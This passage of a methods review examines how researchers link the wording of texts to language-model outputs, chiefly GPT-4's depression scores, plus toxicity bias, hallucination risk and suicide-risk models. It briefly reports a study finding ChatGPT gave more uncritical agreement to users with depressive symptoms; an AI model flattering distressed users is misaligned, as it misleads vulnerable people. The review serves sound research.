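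Both models did better when they cited evidence, except in GPT-5's scores for slowness or restlessness. GPT-5 cited evidence for that symptom in only about 44 essays, too few for a reliable comparison. Other figures in the table also come from small numbers of essays. GPT-4's 0.75 for suicidal thoughts is based on about 53, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.60 to 0.85.

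#### Suicidal thoughts

That whole range is far above 0.21, the correlation for the roughly 900 essays in which GPT-4 cited nothing about suicidal thoughts. For GPT-5 the corresponding correlation is 0.05, which could easily occur by chance if its inferred scores were unrelated to what people reported.

This does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 was worse at detecting suicidal thoughts. It cited evidence for them in about 124 essays, more than twice as many as GPT-4. If some of the additional citations were of real but indirect hints, those essays moved from the inferred group to the cited group, and the essays left in the inferred group gave GPT-5 less to infer from. Scores can also vary more in the cited group, where the cited passage may be a denial, which gets a 0, or a plain statement, which may get a 3. An essay that never mentions suicidal thoughts will usually get a 0, as in the published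 example, so the inferred scores hardly vary and cannot correlate strongly with other measures.

The essay question asked people to write about whatever was most important to them and did not mention suicide, so an essay that leaves it out is weak evidence that the writer has no suicidal thoughts. But once a 0 goes into the total, whatever its cause, it looks the same to a clinic as a denial. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids this problem with a prompt that asks the model whether a social media post gives evidence of each symptom and lets it answer "unclear" when the post does not say either way. GPT-4 had no such option and had to give a number for every symptom.

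#### Inferring one symptom from another

Ganesan and colleagues used regression to estimate how the cited scores affected the inferred ones. When GPT-4 cited nothing for loss of interest, the cited scores for low mood (β = 0.49) and trouble concentrating (0.24) predicted the score it inferred. Cited sleep problems predicted inferred scores for appetite (0.24) and tiredness (0.18). Low mood and loss of interest predicted the inferred score for suicidal thoughts only weakly, with coefficients of 0.10 to 0.17.

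The researchers interpret these patterns as part of GPT-4's schema of depression, the way it relates the symptoms to one another. Some relation was bound to appear, since they had instructed GPT-4 to infer missing symptoms from the ones it had found. But they did not tell it which symptoms were evidence for which others, so the differences between the coefficients do reflect something about the model. The largest coefficient, 0.60 for inferring low mood from loss of interest, is the least reliable, because GPT-4 cited low mood in 96% of the essays and had to infer it in only about 34.

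The same instruction may explain a difference between GPT-4's scores and those from the self-report questionnaire. Slowness or restlessness correlated more strongly with the other symptoms in GPT-4's scores than in self-report. GPT-4 inferred 97% of its scores for this symptom, and if it derived them from the other symptoms, that would strengthen the correlation. It also inferred 94% of its scores for suicidal thoughts, but these correlated more weakly with the other symptoms than in self-report. When a distressed writer mentions neither symptom, GPT-4 apparently infers some slowness but not suicidal thoughts.

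### The word analysis

Ganesan and colleagues then analysed words rather than symptoms, in two stages. They first divided each essay into the passages that GPT-4 had cited for clearly stated symptoms and the remaining text, and calculated the relative frequency of each n-gram in both parts. The published example has 59 words, 15 of them cited. "Feel" occurs once in each part, so its frequency is 1/15, or 6.7%, in the cited part and 1/44, or 2.3%, in the rest. Comparing the two frequencies across all the essays gives a Cohen's d for each n-gram, which is positive if the n-gram is more typical of cited passages.

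The researchers excluded n-grams that fewer than ten people used and those with numbers or special characters. If apostrophes count as special characters, as they normally do, the second rule removes "haven't been depressed", "can't sleep" and "don't enjoy", which are some of the most natural ways to deny or describe a symptom.

The first version of the study, *Explaining GPT-4's Schema of Depression Using Machine Behavior Analysis*, found 56 n-grams that were significantly more typical of the cited passages and 30 that were more typical of the rest. The first group included "depressed", "sad", "down", "tired", "energy" and "sleep". The second group was mostly grammatical words, plus a few nouns such as "pandemic" and "home", which are to be expected in essays from August 2020.

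For the second stage, Ganesan and colleagues kept the n-grams that passed a pointwise mutual information filter and correlated each one's frequency in the whole essay with GPT-4's total. In the revised version, which uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 10 of the 17 cited n-grams correlated significantly with the total. The only significant uncited n-gram was "it", whose correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the totals.

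The 2024 version used a Bonferroni correction and reported that 12 of the 25 cited n-grams in its chart were significant. The essays and the GPT-4 version were the same, so the difference in counts must come from choices in the analysis. The exact number of significant words therefore means little, but the contrast between cited and uncited words appears in both versions. Both stages of the analysis use the same essays, but this is less of a problem than usual because the researchers did not choose the words by their correlation with the total.

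#### "Not been depressed"

"Not been depressed" and "happy" correlated strongly and negatively with GPT-4's total score, while "have been depressed", "sleep" and "low" correlated positively. GPT-4 evidently cites denials as well as complaints, so a cited n-gram can be a sign that the writer is well.

These phrases show why it helps to count runs of three words. Compare two possible answers to the essay question:

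| N-gram | "I have been depressed" | "I have not been depressed" |
|---|---|---|
| "depressed" | yes | yes |
| "been depressed" | yes | yes |
| "have been depressed" | yes | no |
| "not been depressed" | no | yes |

The single word and the pair appear in both answers, so neither can distinguish the answers. Someone who tested only single words might find a weak correlation for "depressed" and conclude that GPT-4 gives little weight to the most relevant word in the essay.

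A filter based on mutual information tends to discard phrases with "not", but it kept "not been depressed", probably because the question led so many people to write "been depressed". Three-word phrases capture only the simplest negations. "I have not been depressed this week, but last week I could hardly get up" contains the phrase and should still get a substantial score. "I would not say that I have been depressed" contains "have been depressed" and means something close to the opposite.

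### Whether GPT-4 relies on the words it cites

Ganesan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's explanations were generally faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the scores, and that there was "little evidence" that GPT-4 relied on other linguistic cues. They reason that if GPT-4 had quoted sentences about sadness but based its scores on mentions of the pandemic, the word "pandemic" should correlate with the total scores, and it does not.

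The sample is large enough to give that argument some support. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 25 uncited n-grams, a test on 955 essays would detect a true correlation of 0.15 about 94% of the time. A strong overall association between GPT-4's totals and "pandemic" or "home" is therefore unlikely. This matters because a model that gave higher scores to everyone who mentioned the pandemic would measure depression poorly.

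It is also plausible that a few plain phrases contain most of what GPT-4 needed. In the same survey, participants described their mood both in five words and in an essay. Models trained on the answers predicted the PHQ-9 total at 0.68 from the five words and 0.69 from the essay, so longer text seems to add little to a few well-chosen words.

The correlations still don't fully support the conclusion, mainly because of the prompt. If GPT-4 followed the three steps, the words it cited had to correlate with the total. That correlation would show that GPT-4 followed the instructions, which is worth checking, but a clinic that asks only for a depression score might get scores that depend on other words.

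Kaliosis and colleagues give some reason to expect a difference. In most of their comparisons, Llama 3.1's totals agreed better with self-report when they asked for the total directly than when they added up its scores for four groups of symptoms. With no additional information in the prompt, the correlation was 0.443 for the direct total and 0.407 for the sum. A direct score may draw on something in the text that the parts leave out, although they studied a different model and disorder. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* also includes a prompt that asks only for the total. Running DLA on totals from both kinds of prompt, for the same essays, would show how much the list of words depends on the instructions.

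The words in the results have a similar problem. "Have been depressed" and "not been depressed" repeat the essay question, and "depressed", "down", "tired" and "energy" all appear in the symptom descriptions that GPT-4 received with every essay. Ganesan and colleagues correctly point out that the cited words match earlier research on the language of depression. But asking people whether they have been depressed, and then asking a model to find passages about feeling down, depressed or tired, will produce a list much like this one. The correlations show that GPT-4 gives higher totals to people who say they are depressed, but they would be more informative if the essays answered a neutral question, such as how the last two weeks had been.

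#### Evidence outside the cited passages

GPT-4 inferred about three quarters of the symptom scores without citing any text, and the published example suggests that it inferred them from other parts of the essay. In that example, it based the point for loss of interest partly on a tone of "resentment", but the word "resentful" is outside the cited passages. It based the point for slowness or restlessness on "avoiding talking to people", which it quoted in the second step. The word analysis takes its cited passages only from the first step, so it counts this phrase as uncited. If GPT-4's stated reasons are accurate, two of the nine points came at least partly from text that the analysis treats as having no role.

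One essay cannot show how common this is. In most cases, the inferred scores may depend almost entirely on the cited ones, as the prompt intended. The regression coefficients between symptoms do not show whether this is so, because they measure how much the inferred scores rise with the cited ones, not how much variation is left for other parts of the text to explain.

The second stage also counts words regardless of where they occur. Once "sleep" is on the list of cited words, every use counts, including those in sentences GPT-4 did not cite. The positive correlation between "sleep" and the total therefore does not show that the cited uses were responsible.

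#### Words the analysis could not find

Most of the uncited n-grams were grammatical words, which few people would expect to affect a depression score much. Mentions of losing a job, getting divorced or being ill are more plausible hidden influences. People describe these events in many different ways, so few phrases about them were likely to pass the first stage. "Resentful" may well have failed it. The test therefore found no significant uncited words partly because of which words reached it.

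A word can affect GPT-4's scores without being statistically significant, especially if few people use it. Even if the Benjamini-Hochberg correction covered just the 17 cited n-grams, a phrase used by ten writers would be significant only if their total scores averaged about 4 points higher than everyone else's, assuming a standard deviation of 6. A phrase that raised scores by 2 points would usually not be significant, though 2 points can move a person from mild to moderate depression. Some of the seven cited n-grams that were not significant may have had effects like this.

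Other words in the same essays could also account for any of the correlations that passed. A more direct test would remove the cited passages from some essays and uncited passages of similar length from others, then compare how much the scores changed.

Ganesan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their results apply to GPT-4's use in assessing depression, not in other stages of treatment. The sample was fairly small and mostly British. Each person wrote at only one point in time, so the study cannot show how well GPT-4 would track changes in someone's symptoms.

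### Newer models

The study used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as 26 March 2026 and recommends GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as a replacement. For GPT-5, Ganesan and colleagues report how the symptoms relate to one another and how cited and inferred scores compare with self-report, but they report no word analysis, so it is unknown whether the same n-grams are associated with GPT-5's totals.

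The symptom results give some reason to doubt it. GPT-5 cited loss of interest in 41% of the essays, compared with 54% for GPT-4, and cited suicidal thoughts more than twice as often as GPT-4 did. Ganesan and colleagues also ranked the nine symptoms by how severe a person's depression typically is before each one appears. Suicidal thoughts came last in both the self-report scores and GPT-4's, but seventh in GPT-5's, ahead of slowness and changes in appetite. GPT-5 found signs of suicidal thoughts in less depressed writers, so it must be responding to something different in their essays, which a new word analysis might identify.

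Ganesan and colleagues promised to publish GPT-4's replies with the essays, so that other researchers can repeat the word analysis with different filters and covariates, but they can no longer change a sentence in an essay and get a new score from the same model.

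## Word-level studies of other model outputs and of chat logs

Few researchers have tested individual words against a language model's own risk scores, as Ganesan and colleagues did. More have related a text's wording to another model output, such as a wrong answer or a "toxic" label, or have used people's conversations with a model to study the people. Most of these studies use methods related to DLA, which either test a few features chosen in advance or combine many features in one predictive model.

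### Toxicity classifiers and African American English

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive or offensive posts. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026).

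*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates the dialect of a tweet with a topic model trained on 60 million tweets. The outcome is a model's label, as in the GPT-4 study, but the feature is a whole dialect. Comparing the estimated dialect with a classifier's labels is like running DLA with a single topic. It can show that the dialect is correlated with the label, but not which words or constructions are responsible.

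The classifiers learned the association from tweets that people had labelled. When Sap and colleagues told these annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so at least part of the association came from their misjudgements. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same bias each time.

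Biased labels also make the problem hard to measure. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags. If annotators wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive, a classifier that flags it appears correct. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect abuse while ignoring signs of African American English. This substantially reduced the false positive rate for that dialect, with little loss of overall performance. Errors in the test labels would affect that result too.

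In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) still found the bias in most of the tools they tested on text from YouTube, Twitter and interviews. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that one widely used classifier gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average. That ratio does not show how many more posts a website would hide, because that depends on the site's cutoff. For example, scores of 0.09 and 0.05 have a ratio of 1.8, but a site that hides posts scoring above 0.5 would hide neither.

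Sabadin and colleagues describe a test of four models on harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in solidarity. The models classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, but they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. They seem to have labelled the sentences based on the slur rather than the meaning.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) breaks the dialect down into its grammatical features and measures which continuation a language model prefers. All six models tested tended to prefer standard English, even after a passage in African American English. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference most strongly. The same breakdown would be useful for studying a classifier, though this result does not show that negative concord raises toxicity scores.

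### Questions and prompts that go with errors

A question's wording can also be associated with a model's mistakes. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, using 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. A language model checked each question for 17 features, such as vagueness and negation. The researchers had each question paraphrased six times, to reduce the chance that GPT-4o had memorised the answer, but did not rewrite questions to add or remove these features. They then counted how many of the six versions led to a hallucination. They classed a question as "safe" if none did, "borderline" if one to three did and "risky" if four or more did.

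To decide whether one of GPT-4o's answers was a hallucination, they added a language model's yes-or-no verdict, weighted 0.6, to two measures of similarity in wording, weighted 0.3 and 0.1. A total above 0.5 counted as a hallucination. The two similarity measures can add up to only 0.4, so the language model's verdict always decides the result.

The study is only related to DLA, because its main analysis puts all the features into one regression. It also reports each feature's individual correlation, which sometimes disagrees with the regression result. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature goes with higher risk when the other features are held fixed.

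| Feature of the question | Correlation with risk on its own | Odds ratio with other features held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 0.27 | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 0.16 | 1.76 |
| Negation | 0.03 | 1.36 |
| Mismatch between question and task | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Length | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| Answerability | −0.23 | 0.33 |

A mismatch between question and task was associated with higher risk when tested alone, but with slightly lower risk once the regression included the other features. Longer questions were safer overall, but among questions that called for a free-form answer, risk rose sharply with length. A researcher who pooled all the questions and tested only length would therefore give the wrong advice to people who want free-form answers.

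Watson and colleagues say that their correlations are not evidence of causes, and that some features cannot change without changing the meaning. For example, making an unanswerable question answerable changes what it asks. They still recommend rewriting questions to be more specific, state their purpose and clarify words with several meanings. Making questions more specific has the most support. Words with several meanings had an odds ratio of only 1.10, and the study did not test whether any of these rewrites helps.

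Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, started with 100 pairs of definitions that tell a model how to sort software requirements into two classes. They had a language model paraphrase each pair 90 times, asking it each time to raise, lower or preserve one of 30 linguistic features. They then measured how well five small open models classified 625 requirements using the resulting 9,000 prompts.

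Many of the 124 features the researchers measured were correlated, so they trained models to predict performance from all of them together rather than testing each one separately. The best method explained 38% to 42% of the variation in performance. A linear method explained only about 16%, so linear correlations would miss much of the pattern. The strongest predictor was the share of noun compounds, such as "quality requirements", and prompts with a higher share did worse. Variety of vocabulary made no difference to performance.

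The figure of 38% to 42% may be too high for new prompts. The researchers split the prompts so that each targeted feature was evenly represented in the training and test sets, but the 90 paraphrases of one original could be divided between the two. A flexible method can learn that paraphrases of a certain original tend to do badly, then recognise others in the test set. The paraphrasing also does not isolate the effect of a feature. Only 31% of the targeted features moved in the intended direction both in paraphrases meant to raise them and in those meant to lower them, and a paraphrase that shortens a sentence usually changes other things too.

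### Suicide risk

Models' suicide risk ratings would be an obvious outcome for DLA, but studies that test which words are associated with those ratings are hard to find, even among those published in 2025 and 2026. More often, studies compare a model's ratings with experts' ratings, as *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) does. As with GPT-4's depression scores, agreement with experts does not show which words the ratings depend on.

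In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) had GPT models assess 125 artificial journal entries that differed in the severity of suicidal thoughts, length, readability and use of emojis. The study can relate these few broad properties to the ratings, but 125 entries are too few for a search through individual words. Testing 1,000 words with a Bonferroni correction would leave only correlations above about 0.35 significant.

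#### Words in a model's reasoning

McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, analysed the words a small reasoning model wrote in its intermediate steps before answering. The model read the discharge notes of 11,954 hospital patients and estimated each patient's risk of suicide in the next 12 months as a number from 0 to 1. Unlike the depression scores, this number is a forecast. About one patient in six later died by suicide or accident, and the researchers had matched the others to these patients on age, sex and other characteristics.

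The estimates ranked patients correctly 64% of the time, measured by a form of the AUC used for data on when deaths occur. A version of the model without written reasoning also reached 64%, and GPT-4o reached 67%. McCoy and Perlis say neither their model nor GPT-4o is accurate enough for clinical use.

They then tested each word in the reasoning with a separate logistic regression, adjusted for age, sex and race, and corrected for the number of tests. This is effectively DLA, except that the outcome was whether the patient died rather than the model's estimate. Words about substance use, such as "detox", were associated with more deaths, and words about medical problems, such as "chest pain", with fewer. If a note describes detox treatment, the reasoning will probably mention it too, so the word would be associated with deaths even if it had no effect on the estimate. Testing the same words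 against the model's estimates would be closer to what Ganesan and colleagues did and require no new data.

McCoy and Perlis also sorted the reasoning into 25 topics. They tested which topics were associated with correct and incorrect predictions, separately among the sixth of patients with the highest estimates and the sixth with the lowest.

| Topic in the reasoning | Group | Odds ratio for death | What it implies |
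|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | Highest estimates | 1.54 | High estimates were more often right |
| Surgical procedures | Highest estimates | 0.79 | High estimates were more often wrong |
| Age and other illnesses | Highest estimates | 0.77 | High estimates were more often wrong |
| Falls and injuries | Lowest estimates | 1.55 | Low estimates were more often wrong |

The article's abstract lists surgery and age-related illness among the topics associated with correct predictions, but the odds ratios indicate the opposite. Among patients with high risk estimates, those for whom the model's reasoning dealt with surgery were less likely to die, so their estimates were wrong more often.

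The result for falls may come from a mismatch between the prompt, which asked about suicide, and the outcome, which included accidental deaths. A frail patient who had fallen once and later died in another fall would count as a missed case, even if the model was right that the patient was not suicidal. The finding for substance abuse is more dependable, because substance abuse was still associated with death when the researchers counted only recorded suicides.

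Another topic, about access to lethal means such as guns, was associated with fewer deaths. McCoy and Perlis suggest that the reasoning may often have included statements that a patient had no such access. Topics and single words cannot distinguish these from statements that a patient did have access.

#### How responses vary with the risk a user describes

The outcome can also be a model's reply to someone at risk. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with an open model, OLMo-2-32b. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, in an order that varied between clients. The therapists put each message into their own words, then annotated the replies, 829 in total, for whether they named the danger, showed empathy,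 suggested help or invited the user to keep talking.

In the first turn of a conversation, the model acknowledged the risk in an estimated 85% of replies to disclosures of past self-injury, but only 27% for past suicidal thoughts. Yet past suicidal thoughts were far more likely than hopelessness to prompt a referral to a specific service, such as a crisis line. The model often responded to suicidal thoughts by giving a phone number without saying what the danger was. Whether it seemed sensitive to them therefore depends on whether a researcher measures acknowledgement or referral.

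The researchers assigned the risk factors instead of searching for words, so this is not DLA. Assigning them makes the differences between risk factors easier to interpret, although each factor appeared in only a few scripted statements. Judd and colleagues' main conclusion is less secure. They found that the model became less likely to invite further conversation as users disclosed more risk factors, and by the seventh message it was only 16% as likely to do so as at the start. But every message added a risk factor, so the decline may be due to the length of the conversation. Ruling that out would require conversations of the same length without the risk factors.

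### ChatGPT conversations and depressive symptoms

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* uses DLA itself, but its outcome is people's depression scores rather than a model's judgements. The 766 participants shared 187,093 ChatGPT conversations and filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. 195 of them scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms. The researchers tested whether single words, LIWC categories and 100 topics correlated with scoring above or below that threshold, using the users' messages, ChatGPT's replies and both together. The table gives some of the correlations with scoring 10 or more.

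| Feature | Users' messages | ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|---|
| All pronouns | 0.156 | 0.203 |
| "She", "he" and related words | 0.186 | 0.137 |
| Negation | 0.117 | 0.135 |
| Work | −0.112 | −0.124 |
| Strongest single word | "her", 0.188 | "things", 0.230 |

"I" and related words, the pronouns that depression research usually focuses on, correlated with symptoms at only 0.116 in users' messages, below "she" and "he". One likely reason is that people with more symptoms talked more about other people. Relationship problems made up 4.4% of their conversations, compared with 2.2% in the other group. Gender may also contribute, since women made up 58.5% of the higher-symptom group and 43.4% of the other, and the study did not adjust these correlations for gender.

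No topic was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. With 100 topics and a false discovery rate of 5%, a correlation of about 0.13 would have been enough for a single topic to pass, so every topic's correlation must have been below that. Most people use ChatGPT for many different tasks, which may hide differences in the few conversations about their feelings.

#### How well the words predict symptoms

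The best predictive model used the LIWC categories in users' messages and had an AUC of 0.591, so it correctly ranked a random pair of participants, one from each group, about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Facebook posts gave 69% in the hospital study.

At its default cutoff, the model flagged 48.7% of the higher-symptom group. Of all the people it flagged, 34.1% belonged to that group, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random. In a sample of this size, it would flag about 280 people, including about 95 from the higher-symptom group, and miss another 100 from that group. The researchers conclude that the predictions are too weak for screening.

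The questionnaire covers two weeks, but half of the participants had used ChatGPT in at least 13 months. When the researchers used only conversations from the two weeks before the survey, the difference in first-person pronouns fell by about half (Cohen's d from 0.29 to 0.15) and was no longer significant. The pronouns may reflect lasting differences between people more than their current symptoms. But participants had a median of only seven conversations in those two weeks, and so little text would also weaken a real difference.

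#### Why the replies contain the signal

The strongest single-word correlations came from ChatGPT's replies. Besides "things", the words included "really", "wants" and "trying", along with "don" and "t", presumably the two halves of "don't". These correlations alone don't establish that ChatGPT recognises depressed users and talks to them differently.

A simpler explanation is that the replies reflect the conversation. A useful reply to someone who asks why her sister is angry will contain "she" and probably "wants" or "trying", unlike a reply about a spreadsheet. A user's "I" also tends to become "you" in the reply, and "you" in the replies did correlate with higher symptoms, at 0.136. People in the higher-symptom group asked for advice more often relative to information, so the replies they received would contain more advice language even if ChatGPT treated everyone identically.

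Copying the user's pronouns cannot be the whole explanation. If pronoun rates in replies depended on symptoms only through the rates in users' messages, they could not correlate with symptoms more strongly than the users' rates do, but the correlation was 0.203 for replies and 0.156 for users' messages. Chance may account for some of that gap. The subject of the conversation and the kind of help requested can account for more, because they affect replies in ways that the user's pronoun count does not capture. Replies are also often longer than the messages they answer, which makes their word frequencies less noisy.

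In the same study, a language model rated ChatGPT's replies for uncritical agreement with the user, and the higher-symptom group received more of it (d = 0.29). The difference was small and no longer significant (p = 0.37) after the researchers adjusted for topic, ChatGPT version, date and the participants' characteristics. The study reports no such adjustment for the words in the replies, so "things" and "trying" may reflect only what people with more symptoms ask about.

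## Why a correlated word may not be one the model uses

In the study of ChatGPT histories, "things" and "trying" may correlate with users' symptoms only because of what those users asked about. Similarly, a word in an essay can correlate with a model's depression score only because the model is responding to something else in the essay that tends to appear with it.

A confounder is something that affects the outcome and is also correlated with the supposed cause. When the outcome is a person's health, a confounder can be almost anything in the person's life, including income, diet and access to a doctor. A model's score has fewer possible confounders, because the writer's poverty, illness or real level of depression can affect it only through the essay. Fong and Grimmer make the same point about readers in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, writing that when the cause is a text, "every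 possible confounder is contained within the text". This stops being true if the prompt also gives the writer's age, or if a chatbot carries over notes from earlier conversations.

Confounders can be hard to find even when we know where they are. When an essay contains "tired", the model may be responding to any other word in it, or to a property that word counts miss. Essays that mention tiredness may mostly be about illness, and the model may respond to that topic. They may also be longer, which leaves more room for other symptoms, or written in a flatter style. People who write "tired" may also be less likely to write "I have not been depressed", and the model may be responding to the absence of that denial.

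### "Tired" and "hopeless"

Suppose a model responds to only one word, "hopeless". The frequency of "hopeless" correlates at 0.60 with the model's score, and the rest of the variation in the scores is random. People who write "hopeless" also tend to write "tired", and the two frequencies correlate at 0.50. If "tired" has no other connection with the score, its correlation with the score is 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.30.

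That correlation is more than twice the 0.13 a word needs, in 955 essays, to pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests. Correcting for multiple tests cannot help here, because the correlation is not due to chance and would appear again in new essays. But deleting "tired" from an essay would not change the score.

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities go together once a third is held fixed. For "tired" and the score, with "hopeless" held fixed, it is

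(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0

Among essays that use "hopeless" equally often, those that use "tired" more often do not score higher. The same would be true of every other word connected with the score only through "hopeless". Such a word has an even chance of passing the Bonferroni correction if its correlation with "hopeless" is about 0.22, so one influential word could put dozens of others on the list.

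The order of the list can mislead too. Suppose the model also raises its score for "numb" and lowers it for "therapist", perhaps because seeing a therapist suggests that the writer is getting help. The table shows each word's effect as the change in the score, in standard deviations, when use of that word rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same.

| Word | Effect on the score | Correlation with "hopeless" | Correlation with the score |
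|---|---|---|---|
| "hopeless" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "tired" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "numb" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "therapist" | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |

DLA would rank "tired" above "numb", although of the two only "numb" affects the risk score. It would leave out "therapist", the word with the second-largest effect, because people who write "therapist" also tend to write "hopeless", which raises their scores by as much as "therapist" lowers them.

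### Separate regressions and joint regressions

Instead of testing one word at a time, a joint regression predicts the score from all four words at once. With enough essays, it would recover the effects in the table, but it works much less well with a real vocabulary.

Some words and phrases almost always occur together. Suppose "worn" and "worn out" correlate at 0.95, and the model responds only to "worn out", with an effect of 0.20. Separate regressions on 955 essays would give correlations of about 0.19 for "worn" and 0.20 for "worn out", so both would be on the list. In a joint regression, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.10. The estimates might be 0 for "worn" and 0.20 for "worn out" in one sample, and 0.10 for each in another. The split between them would be largely due to chance, although their sum would be fairly stable.

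With 1,000 words and 955 essays, an ordinary joint regression has no unique answer, because many sets of weights fit the scores perfectly. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights. Some penalties reduce most weights to exactly zero, and when two words carry nearly the same information, chance variation in the sample can determine which one keeps a nonzero weight.

Schwartz and colleagues ran a separate regression for each word because they wanted to find every word that correlates strongly with a trait when tested alone. This was a sensible choice for describing people. They discuss an earlier study of 2,044 emails from the energy company Enron, which used a penalised regression to find the words that mark messages sent up or down a hierarchy. In their view, that method makes a good predictive model because it looks for the set of words that predicts best together.

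Neither kind of regression directly shows what produced a model's score. A joint regression controls only for the variables the researcher includes. If the researcher drops "hopeless" because fewer than 1% of writers use it, "tired" will keep its association with the score however many other words are in the regression. Leaving out tone, or the order in which an essay presents its complaints, can have the same effect. A joint regression is still a useful check on a list of words from DLA, especially if the researcher first merges near-duplicates such as "worn" and "worn out". A word that loses its association once a few others are included is a poor first choice for an experiment.

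### The dispute over single-word correlations

Researchers who build language datasets have argued about the related question of whether a correlation between one word and a label is ever legitimate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that all such correlations are spurious in any task that requires understanding language. Their example is "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not judge a review by it alone. On their view, "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews in a dataset that tested understanding.

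They also show why real datasets are never like this. Suppose a source contains as many negative as positive reviews with "amazing", and collectors discard one in five of the negative reviews they come across and draw a replacement. About 56% of the collected reviews with the word will then be positive. The imbalance would not be statistically significant in 100 such reviews, but it would be highly significant in 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but no smaller.

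Models do learn from these imbalances. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they chose the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically and the 50 least, and gave the model each word on its own. The average probability of the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words than for the weakly linked ones. For another model, trained on a collection about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the models may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

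Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition treats very different kinds of correlation as the same. If 80% of a restaurant's pizza reviews are positive and 80% of its sushi reviews are negative, "pizza" will correlate with positive reviews, as "amazing" does. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change how positive the sentence is, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail wherever customers prefer the sushi, whereas relying on "amazing" is much safer because tastes vary more from place to place than the meanings of words do.

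Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect a text's sentiment without correlating with it. Suppose every review says that the food "was great", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" or "wasn't great", and each phrase is equally common. "Great" and "wasn't" each appear in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so neither correlates with sentiment. Yet in any of these reviews, adding or removing the negation or swapping the adjective for its opposite reverses the sentiment.

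A balance this exact is very unlikely in real text. Nearly every word will correlate with the label at least slightly, so correlation alone cannot identify the problematic ones. Eisenstein concludes that someone has to use knowledge of the task to decide which words should not affect the answer.

The disagreement is partly about aims. Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. A clinic similarly wants accurate scores, and its model's scores ought to correlate with "hopeless", since most people who write that word about themselves are doing badly. Eisenstein's test seems better for this purpose. "Semester" and "pandemic" should not change a depression score when the symptoms are the same, so if they correlate with it, they should be investigated first.

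Counting phrases instead of words doesn't settle which correlations are suspect. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the strict position to some combinations of words, on the grounds that a model that can exploit single words can exploit those too. By that standard, the correlation between "not been depressed" and low scores would also be suspect, even though the phrase is about as direct as evidence in an essay can be.

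### When a property of a text counts as a cause

Political scientists had the same problem when they studied how campaign messages affect voters. They could assign texts to readers at random, but they wanted to know the effect of one property of a text, such as an attack on an opponent. Fong and Grimmer set out the conditions under which the average difference in response between texts with and without a property equals the property's effect. For a model that scores essays, the conditions are as follows.

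1. The score of an essay depends only on that essay. This fails if the researcher puts several essays into one prompt.
2. Which reader gets which text has nothing to do with how that reader would respond. One model scoring every essay under the same instructions meets this condition automatically.
3. The property being tested and the text's other properties together account for the average response, and every combination of the other properties occurs both with and without the one being tested.
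4. The other properties either are unrelated to the one being tested or have no effect on the score.

"Tired" fails the fourth condition, because "hopeless" is related to it and affects the score. Fong and Grimmer use an invented example to show that random assignment cannot fix this. The table gives the percentage of people who vote after seeing each kind of advertisement.

| | Not about policy | About policy |
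|---|---|---|
| Advertisement without an attack | 40% | 50% |
| Advertisement with an attack | 35% | 39% |

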